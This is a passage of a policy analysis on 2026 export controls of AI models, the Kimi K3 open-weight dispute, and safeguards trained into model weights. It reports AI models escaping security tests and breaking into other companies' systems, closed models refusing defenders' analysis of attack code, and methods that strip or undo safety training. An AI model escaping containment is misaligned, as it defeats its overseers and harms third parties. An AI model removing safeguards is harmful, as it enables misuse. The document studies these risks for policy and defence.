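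The Commerce Department restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 could go to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. He said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, a commentary published three days later, says that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards.

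The episode may also have influenced other laboratories. A letter had legally bound one company, but the others had seen from it what could happen to a model the government did not like. On the same day as Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The directive was based on the assumption that a foreigner who asks a hosted model a question receives an export. 4E091 had concerned who could hold the weights. Giving the weights to a foreigner probably counts as exporting technology, but someone who uses a hosted model never receives them.

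Exports under the EAR include sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. Harvard Law Review argues that use of Fable is not a release, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. The Bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

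The department's best answer is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. A foreign laboratory that asks a model enough questions can copy part of what makes it valuable without obtaining its weights. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this.

The reply in Harvard Law Review is a comparison to object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR does not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. The comparison helps the student in Boston more than the one in Paris, because sending object code abroad can still be an export. But distillation takes a huge number of answers, so it would justify a limit on bulk use much more easily than a ban on single questions.

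Rozenshtein, the legal scholar who argued that weights are not speech, has suggested that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop something on the control list. An article in Just Security about model outputs makes the related point that controls on weights do not address what a foreign adversary can learn from the answers. Rozenshtein's theory avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it could support controls only on particular answers, and Lutnick's order covered every use of the two models.

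The Harvard Law Review also suggests that the exclusion for published items might have let Anthropic avoid the controls. This seems unlikely, because the exclusion depends on the public having the item itself. Millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them could obtain the weights or pass them on.

Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing that access to a hosted model is not an export. It also relied on the exemption for informational materials, which had helped TikTok in 2020. The government withdrew the directive a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. With no ruling against it, the department could then send a similar letter to another company.

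### Open-weight models in the week of the directive

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence on 13 June, the day after Anthropic switched its models off. It advertised that companies from any country could download the model and run it on their own hardware. On 14 June the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

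Graylin and Rosenwasser write that all three announcements were responses to the directive. That is plausible for the advertising and perhaps for the timing, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes too long to train to have been started in response. Z.ai must have been close to releasing it already, and the directive gave the company an argument for selling it.

The department could not have stopped GLM-5.2 with a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic. Z.ai is a Chinese company with little reason to apply for an American licence, the weights were no longer subject to the EAR once they were public because of the published exclusion, and people who had downloaded them could use them without Z.ai. 4E091 would not have helped, because it exempted published weights wherever the developer was based.

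The directive still hindered some attackers. GLM-5.2 was weaker than the best closed models at cyber tasks, so for 18 days a foreign attacker who would have used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to use a less capable model. But the directive also took those models away from people protecting networks. Axios reported that the sudden loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe how businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge, but warn that this hedge is more exposed to politics than people assume. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has recommended open-weight models to customers who want to control their own AI.

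Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that denying others access speeds up the loss of America's lead. They point to OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That rise began long before the directive, so the directive cannot explain it, and price and quality probably mattered more. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service for switching between models, so their behavior is a poor guide to what banks or ministries will do after losing access.

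### Control before publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". The two attempts suggest where those might be. The most legally secure is the transfer of unpublished weights. The department can require a licence and protection against theft before a developer sends these weights to a foreign company or stores them in a foreign data centre. It would not have to argue about whether answering a question is an export, because the recipient would get the weights themselves.

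Controls can also apply during training, before the customer has weights to publish. The Diffusion Rule warned cloud companies to take extra care if they trained a model above the threshold for the American subsidiary of certain foreign companies and then handed over the weights. Controls on chips and rented computing apply even earlier.

Publication itself is much harder to control. Officials know whom to instruct and can still stop the release until the developer uploads the weights, but the published exclusion exists to let people make technology public. If the department sent an "is informed" letter to a developer about to post its weights, the developer could reply that public posting takes them outside the EAR. The department could answer that the weights were still private, and so still subject to the EAR, when the letter arrived. It could avoid this dispute by writing an exception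 to the exclusion, like the one for gun files, but a developer could then challenge the licence requirement as a prior restraint. The Just Security article on open models recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release, rather than trying to keep public information from particular people.

An American rule of this kind would also miss the developers whose models pose much of the danger. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so blocking an American release would deny attackers little unless that model was better than anything Chinese developers had already published. The department could extend the rule to foreign models trained on American chips, as 4E091 did for private weights, but it would struggle to make a Chinese developer comply.

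Other writers had already argued that export controls mostly delay rivals. In August 2026 Schiffer wrote in Just Security that controls can slow an adversary but cannot determine who leads in AI when open-weight releases spread new methods around the world. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, similarly concluded that chip controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

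These objections are strong against export controls meant to win a technological race, but weaker against a short delay meant to prevent misuse. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead gains little if rivals catch up in six months, but a hospital can gain a great deal if someone uses that time to find and fix flaws in its software.

CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that officials face equal danger from controlling too little, which can hand adversaries military capabilities, and from controlling too much. Delay is a better policy when defenders can use the model in the meantime, as they could during the restricted release of Mythos Preview. The directive of 12 June removed everyone's access to Mythos 5, including defenders', and the department let selected organisations use it again two weeks later.

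## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute over banning open-weight models

On 16 July 2026, five weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model and said it would publish the weights. American officials accused Moonshot of copying an American model and threatened it with sanctions. Some reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using any Chinese open-weight models. Much of the American technology industry objected, and the argument soon turned to whether a government could enforce such a ban.

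### The release and the distillation charge

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly nine times as many as GLM-5.3. Within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of a website that users see). *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), by the American security think tank CNAS, reports that no Chinese model had led that leaderboard before. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that K3 also ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index and second on one from Vals AI, another testing company. Moonshot itself said that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". These rankings do not measure how much K3 would help an attacker.

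On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had built a platform for distilling American models on a large scale. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Kratsios named Anthropic's Fable as the source and alleged that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that sanctions and Entity List designations could follow. Exporters need a licence to send American goods or technology to foreign parties on the Entity List.

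Kratsios said that the government had information to support the charge. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported the next day that researchers replied that they had seen no evidence of distillation, and that some credited K3's technical innovations. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also disagreed with the White House, according to Stan (2026) in *White House*, though Nvidia has an interest in how officials view its sales.

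The charge that Moonshot copied Fable is plausible. Stout notes that Anthropic had already accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But those totals cover all three laboratories and do not show that anyone copied Fable. Moonshot also had little time to copy it, because the June directive led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off worldwide for 18 of the 34 days before Moonshot announced K3.

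Even if Moonshot did distil Fable, that may not explain why K3 is so good. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance, and he had little reason to flatter a competitor. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, also thought people overstated the effect of distillation.

Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, the day it had promised and five days after Kratsios's accusation (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). It may have doubted that Washington would act. In June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

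### American action by December 2026

The Commerce Department added companies to the Entity List in November, but Moonshot was not among them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) names seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The department cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, but did not say that they had done so. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies one of the seven as an Alibaba subsidiary. Exporters now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and officials will normally refuse one.

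As of early December, the government does not appear to have sanctioned Moonshot or banned any open-weight model. By then, Moonshot had published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Officials had considered many other measures. An article in Just Security lists a national emergency declaration to restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models, a ban on using them in government systems, disclosure requirements, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. Officials could also apply informal pressure, for example by calling companies before hostile congressional committees.

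In remarks quoted by The Decoder, Ball wrote that the government could, without a formal ban, create enough regulatory risk for "every regulated enterprise" to back off. He warned against frightening the large cloud companies too, since startups would then turn to less reputable hosts. Regulatory pressure would be quick and leave little for a court to review, but it would mainly affect banks and insurers, which are unlikely to use K3 to attack anyone. Stout objects that it would protect American developers from competition without requiring the government to prove that the Chinese models had caused any harm.

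### Who could have set conditions on the release

Between 16 and 27 July the weights were still private, so a government could in principle have required tests or changes before Moonshot published them. The United States had no programme to do this. In August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently left out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. The campaign had opposed restrictions on Chinese models, and MacCarthy thinks it went too far by also winning an exemption from safety review.

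MacCarthy uses Meta to show how odd the exemption is. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, so that version would apparently need no review. Security researchers said K3 had also escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

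Even if the review had included open weights, K3 might not have been tested. American developers cooperate partly because the government could restrict them as it restricted Anthropic, but Moonshot is beyond the reach of most such orders. MacCarthy therefore proposes requiring all models, including foreign and open ones, to comply with American safety rules before they can enter the American market. For a free model, entering the market would mostly mean gaining access to American download sites and cloud companies.

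The European Union already had binding rules. Its AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market, including as a free download, wherever the developer is based. Developers of open models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American rule of January 2025. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the serious risks it finds and report serious incidents. It must also secure the model against attackers, though this has little effect once anyone can download the weights. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

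Whether K3 passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations depends on how many tokens it was trained on and how many weights it uses for each token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights per token. If K3 used 100 billion, for example, it would pass the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities.

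The Commission may have less power over a company like Moonshot in practice than the Act gives it on paper. The duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published K3. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to withdraw a model from the market. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult, and a withdrawal would not delete the copies people already have. The Commission has more influence over developers that also want to sell hosted access or other services in Europe.

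A developer can also avoid the duties by clearly excluding Europe from its licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the European market then takes on the duties instead. This gives the Commission a European company to deal with, but one that did not train the model and may know little about its dangers.

### China's own controls

The Chinese government had the most direct power over K3, since Moonshot operates under its laws. In early July, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS reports that the options went as far as barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links the discussion to worries about the models' hacking abilities. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping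 gave a speech at a conference in Shanghai that called for encouraging open source and for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

China has practical reasons to keep releasing open models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that open releases help offset a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. They expected Beijing to allow unrestricted release of basic models, review frontier models for security, and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. Özcan and colleagues had earlier proposed tiers too, but in their system a model's demonstrated safety would determine how openly its developer may release it.

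On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but it exempts foreigners who use a hosted model through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This is nearly the reverse of the American directive in June, which treated use of a hosted model as an export. The Chinese draft fits the problem of local use better because it focuses on models that leave their operator's servers.

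DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that China's proposed export controls could cover a model ranked as highly as K3. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would ban all exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The Commerce Ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

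The draft leaves room for more releases like K3. The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports and excluded technology that was already public from the controls, much as US rules exclude published technology. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro during the public consultation, which closed on 15 November. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS nevertheless saw a potential shift away from open weights, which he considered a concern for foreign governments and companies.

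If Beijing requires a security review before release, the review could limit the spread of Chinese models more than any American ban. Beijing would also decide what counts as dangerous, and it might care more about attacks on Chinese systems than on foreign ones. The two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, where American officials could raise their own concerns.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

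On 24 July, two days after Kratsios's accusation, American companies published a letter defending open-weight models. The 179 original signatories included few of the companies that sell the leading closed models, but OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX joined later. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also lists Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as signatories, but not Anthropic. Many signatories make money when people use open models, by selling chips, renting out servers or building products on them. OpenAI and Google have less to gain, since open models compete with their main products.

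The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admitted modified copies are difficult to trace or reverse. But they thought defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that letting many researchers examine a model helps find flaws and build safeguards. They also defended ordinary distillation as a common technique and wanted the law to deal separately with unlawful copying. Although the dispute was largely about Chinese models, the letter did not mention China, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* pointed out.

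The signatories had a good example from July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. The company then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Uren quotes the company's claim that this took hours instead of days. Better access programmes for verified defenders could prevent such refusals without open weights, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to another company.

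Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. People had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, and Uren cites a source close to the administration who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobbied for one every few months.

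Amodei's greatest worry is that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the model has open weights, since the government could keep it secret and give it only to the army. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, where open weights may add to the risk. But he thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

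Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. He says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, so stopping it would also benefit Anthropic by preserving its lead, though that does not make the proposal wrong.

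Much of the disagreement between Amodei and the signatories is about whether defenders gain more from open models than attackers do. Amodei expects biology to favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and treatments take years to make and distribute. The Hugging Face case shows that defenders can gain in computer security, where they can use the same model to investigate an attack or repair a flaw, but it provides little evidence about pandemics. Amodei wants such questions settled by testing each model.

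Amodei does not say what should happen when an open model fails its test. A hosted model's provider could add filters or limit access, but a developer that wants to publish weights would have to retrain the model or keep it private. If the government enforces that requirement, it has banned the model. One can therefore oppose a ban on all open-weight models, as Amodei does, and still support banning some of them. MacCarthy explicitly takes both positions, calling a general ban a terrible idea but arguing that tests cannot be enforced unless the government can ban models that fail.

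### Enforcing a ban

A ban would first have to define the models it covers. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The Atlantic Council raised hard cases, such as a Chinese model that an American startup has improved or a modified version hosted in Europe.

If the government banned K3 by name and gave hosting sites a digital fingerprint of the files, changing a single weight would produce a file with a different fingerprint, although the model would behave the same. The government could extend the ban to every model derived from K3, but officials would have to prove where a model came from. They could probably recognise a lightly modified copy by comparing its weights with the original. This comparison would be harder after extensive retraining, and impossible if a company kept its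 weights private and offered only hosted access.

Distillation makes the definition even harder to write. A model trained on K3's answers might have many of K3's abilities but none of its weights. If the ban covers such models, officials need to decide how much training on another model's outputs makes a model a derivative. The same problem arises in deciding how much K3 derives from Fable. If the ban doesn't cover them, a developer can use K3 to train a legal replacement. A ban on everything of Chinese origin would be simpler to write, but it would cover many harmless models and perhaps Rio de Janeiro's model, which is built on Qwen.

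By December, K3 had been available to download for more than four months. A company that received an order would probably delete its copies, because its lawyers would insist on it and employees might report a violation. The government has no list of private individuals who have copies, and would have to search their machines to find them. Tony Peng, a reporter quoted by MacCarthy, concluded that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway.

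MacCarthy replies that an attacker still has to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An American ban can bind all of them. He compares open weights to guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments forbid even though some people break the law. The comparison with guns is weak, since nobody can copy a gun for free. Abuse images are a closer match because, like weights, they are files, but nearly every country forbids them and they have no legitimate use. K3 is legal in most places and useful to many businesses, so foreign sites would have good reason to keep offering it.

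K3's size helps MacCarthy's case. The model takes up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Even if it were compressed to half a byte per weight, holding it in memory would take 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Hardly anyone has such a machine at home, so banning American clouds from hosting K3 would force most private users in the United States to rent servers abroad or use a smaller model. A similar ban would do much less to restrict models that run on a single graphics card.

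A ban would hinder foreign attackers less, because they could download K3 from a Chinese site and rent a server outside the United States. Removing the model from Hugging Face, which people use worldwide, would inconvenience them at first, but copies on foreign sites would soon replace it. MacCarthy accepts that offshore hosts are the real enforcement problem and wants the United States and China to cooperate against dangerous models. Without China's help, an American ban on a Chinese model would mostly restrict Americans. The government would also have to defend the ban in court against claims that it restricts speech.

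### Measures narrower than a ban

A government can restrict particular dealings with a model or its developer without restricting private use. Stout thinks courts are most likely to uphold restrictions on services and transactions. The table compares several of these restrictions with broader bans.

| Measure | Who has to comply | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Use the model for any other work |
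| Order against the developer's services | The developer and its American business partners | Run a copy that needs nothing more from the developer |
| Entity List designation | Anyone exporting American goods or technology to the developer | Download and use its published models |
| Hosting ban | American download sites and cloud companies | Use foreign hosts or their own machines |
| Ban on business use | Companies in the United States | Use the model privately or abroad |
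| Ban on possession | Everyone in the United States | Use it abroad, or secretly at home |

A procurement ban is the easiest to enforce because the government is the customer. The government can require suppliers to declare which models they use and cancel the contract if they lie. This ban would address the concern that a Chinese model might write insecure code for a government system or mishandle official data. It would not stop criminals from using such models, and suppliers would still need to know whether a product contains a modified Chinese model.

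In 2024, the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software to Americans or sending them updates. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the order also made existing copies less useful. A similar order could stop Moonshot from selling hosted access to K3 in the United States, but it would not disable K3 on an American company's server.

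The evidence of weak safeguards also supports some limits on business use. CNAS (2026) reports that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. A rule could reasonably require a hospital that offers such a model to the public to add its own filters, but this would not stop someone from running the model themselves to get help with a scam.

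Stout would rather have American laboratories police access to their hosted models. They can see when accounts are opened, how customers pay and whether thousands of accounts send similar questions, so they can detect distillation long before a regulator does. He argues that restricting open models would reward laboratories for poor security by protecting them from competitors that their poor security helped to create. His proposal is a good answer to the charge against Moonshot, which concerned its use of an American company's model, but it does not address the misuse of K3 itself.

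Stout would treat the complaint that China gives models away to destroy American competitors as a trade dispute and require evidence of injury. He doubts such a case could succeed, because a company normally sells below cost so it can raise prices later, and Moonshot could hardly start charging for weights people already have. Sharma says Chinese companies make the money back another way, by selling cloud services and other products around the free weights. A trade case could examine whether they do this, and the government could restrict those paid services without trying to find every copy of the model.

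## Safeguards trained into the weights

Governments could do little about copies of Kimi K3 people had already downloaded, but Moonshot had decided what the file contained before releasing it. A developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or try to make the finished model hard to retrain. Every copy then carries these safeguards, even on a machine with no internet connection. How well they protect depends on their tamper resistance, or how much further training or other modification they withstand before they fail.

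### Refusal training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. The developer later trains it to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples and rewarding it for declining them. This changes how the model answers but leaves its knowledge in place, so a model that declines to discuss a virus may still contain all the information about that virus in its training text.

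According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards trained into the weights are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Many users lack the skill or motive to try, and refusals still work on them unless they download a model that somebody else has altered. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, produced the framework jointly.

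The most detailed count of altered models comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which found 12,360 Hugging Face pages connected with removing safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original altered models and 8,164 held compressed copies, which need less memory to run. The rest held merged models or harmful training data. An AI model sorted the pages, so the totals are approximate, and several pages can hold the same weights. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) put the number of unprotected models at about 7,000 in November 2025, but that figure came from a simple two-word search, so the difference between the two counts does not measure growth.

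By 10a Labs' count, the number of original altered models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after a program that automated the work became available in late 2025. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Closing such accounts could slow the supply, but anyone else can make new copies.

These numbers measure how easily people can get an unprotected model, not how much harm they do with one. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Some people have legitimate reasons to want a model that does not refuse, as Hugging Face's investigators did in July when closed models would not analyse real attack code.

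Users can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data eroded a model's safety training. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters could therefore make the model less cautious, so it should test the model again before patients use it.

### Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data

If refusals are weak because the model still has dangerous knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, tested this approach in biology. As a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge, the researchers used facts about subjects such as virology that relate to biological weapons but are fairly harmless in themselves.

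Their filter worked in four steps.

1. An existing language model read 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects and listed their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. A small language model scored the remaining documents. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 examples of unwanted biology, ordinary biology and general text.
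4. Documents with a high score were left out, and the others went back in.

The small model used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main one. The strictest version of the filter skipped the small model and removed every document with two or more of the terms. These made up 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in the final part, and included a lot of harmless science. A less strict version used the small model in the final part and removed 5.0% of the documents there.

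The researchers then trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. All had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they also protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject. One variant of circuit breaking added training against simulated attacks.

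Measuring what the models knew was difficult because always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer without reading the question. They also made a harder version in which the model could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

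The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the documents that had supplied the key terms. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the models with circuit breaking. Even training on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge that had been filtered out.

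Filtering seemed to do little harm to the models' general abilities. The researchers saw no overall loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But their models were weaker than other open models of the same size and were never trained as chatbots. Tests on such models would probably not show whether filtering would make a leading model worse at designing medicines.

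The attack also used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the model's original training, and took only 17 hours on two advanced chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The research collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. These requirements would stop most individuals, but not a government or a rich and patient group.

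### Knowledge that the user supplies

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if the fact appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking impaired the models' use of the information, so filtering and circuit breaking cover different weaknesses.

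| Attack | Circuit breaking only | Filtering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the unwanted biology | Fails early | Resists | Resists |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| Further training and the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The weakness matters more now that models can search the web, since the user no longer has to find the paper. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could too, so the model adds little. This is only partly convincing, because someone without training may not understand a paper they find, and a model that explains it well removes that obstacle.

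A model without the background knowledge might also be bad at finding and judging sources, as untrained people are. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of no direct test of this in large models. Such a test would be among the most useful experiments to run, because it would show how much filtering protects against someone with an internet connection. The paper also reports that no known defence against supplied information survives further training.

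### Subjects that suit filtering

Filtering works best for precise facts found in a small part of the training text and badly for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues report that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behavior, perhaps because being rude or obliging takes no special knowledge. Developers also filter image datasets, but a model that has learned to draw people and nudity separately may be able to combine them.

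Computer security is another hard case for filtering because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. Filtering is therefore most useful in biology, where Amodei expects attackers to have the advantage, and least useful against the hacking abilities that have caused most of the recent alarm about open-weight models.

Casper and colleagues also ask whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that passed the filter. Larger models learn more from each document, so they may need stricter filtering. Their training text also covers many languages, so a filter that relies on a list of English terms will miss a paper in Russian or Chinese.

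Despite these gaps, most leading laboratories use a basic form of filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). AISI noted in 2025 that developers had not published their methods or shown how well the methods worked. When a developer says it "filtered" its data, outsiders therefore cannot tell how thoroughly it did so.

### Experiments in 2026

Several experiments in 2026 tried to improve on filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed individual words and fragments instead of whole documents, which spares more of the surrounding harmless text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), this filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as models grew, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

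In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

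| Model size (parameters) | Text needed after filtering alone | Text needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, which is encouraging for its use on large models. But the amounts are tiny, since two million tokens is about a ten-thousandth of the largest model's training text. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted them to retain.

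Filtering alone looks much weaker in this table than in *Deep Ignorance*, where models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which it can probably improve quickly by picking up the style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked models about particular facts, which is a better way to judge misuse, although neither experiment tested whether a model could help someone carry out a dangerous procedure.

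All these language models were small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and 2,700 times as many as the largest in *DETER*. The results suggest that filtering may work better on larger models, but Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards also adds more dangerous ability in larger models.

Developers of specialised biology models already depend on filtering training data. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for the public version of ESM3, a protein model, excludes many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* examines how much computing it takes to restore the missing ability in such models, which nobody had tested before.

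Tse and colleagues also describe an attempt to confine chosen abilities to separate parts of a model during training. A developer could publish the model without those parts and keep the full version on its own servers for approved biologists. So far researchers have shown this only at small scale.

### Training a model to resist retraining

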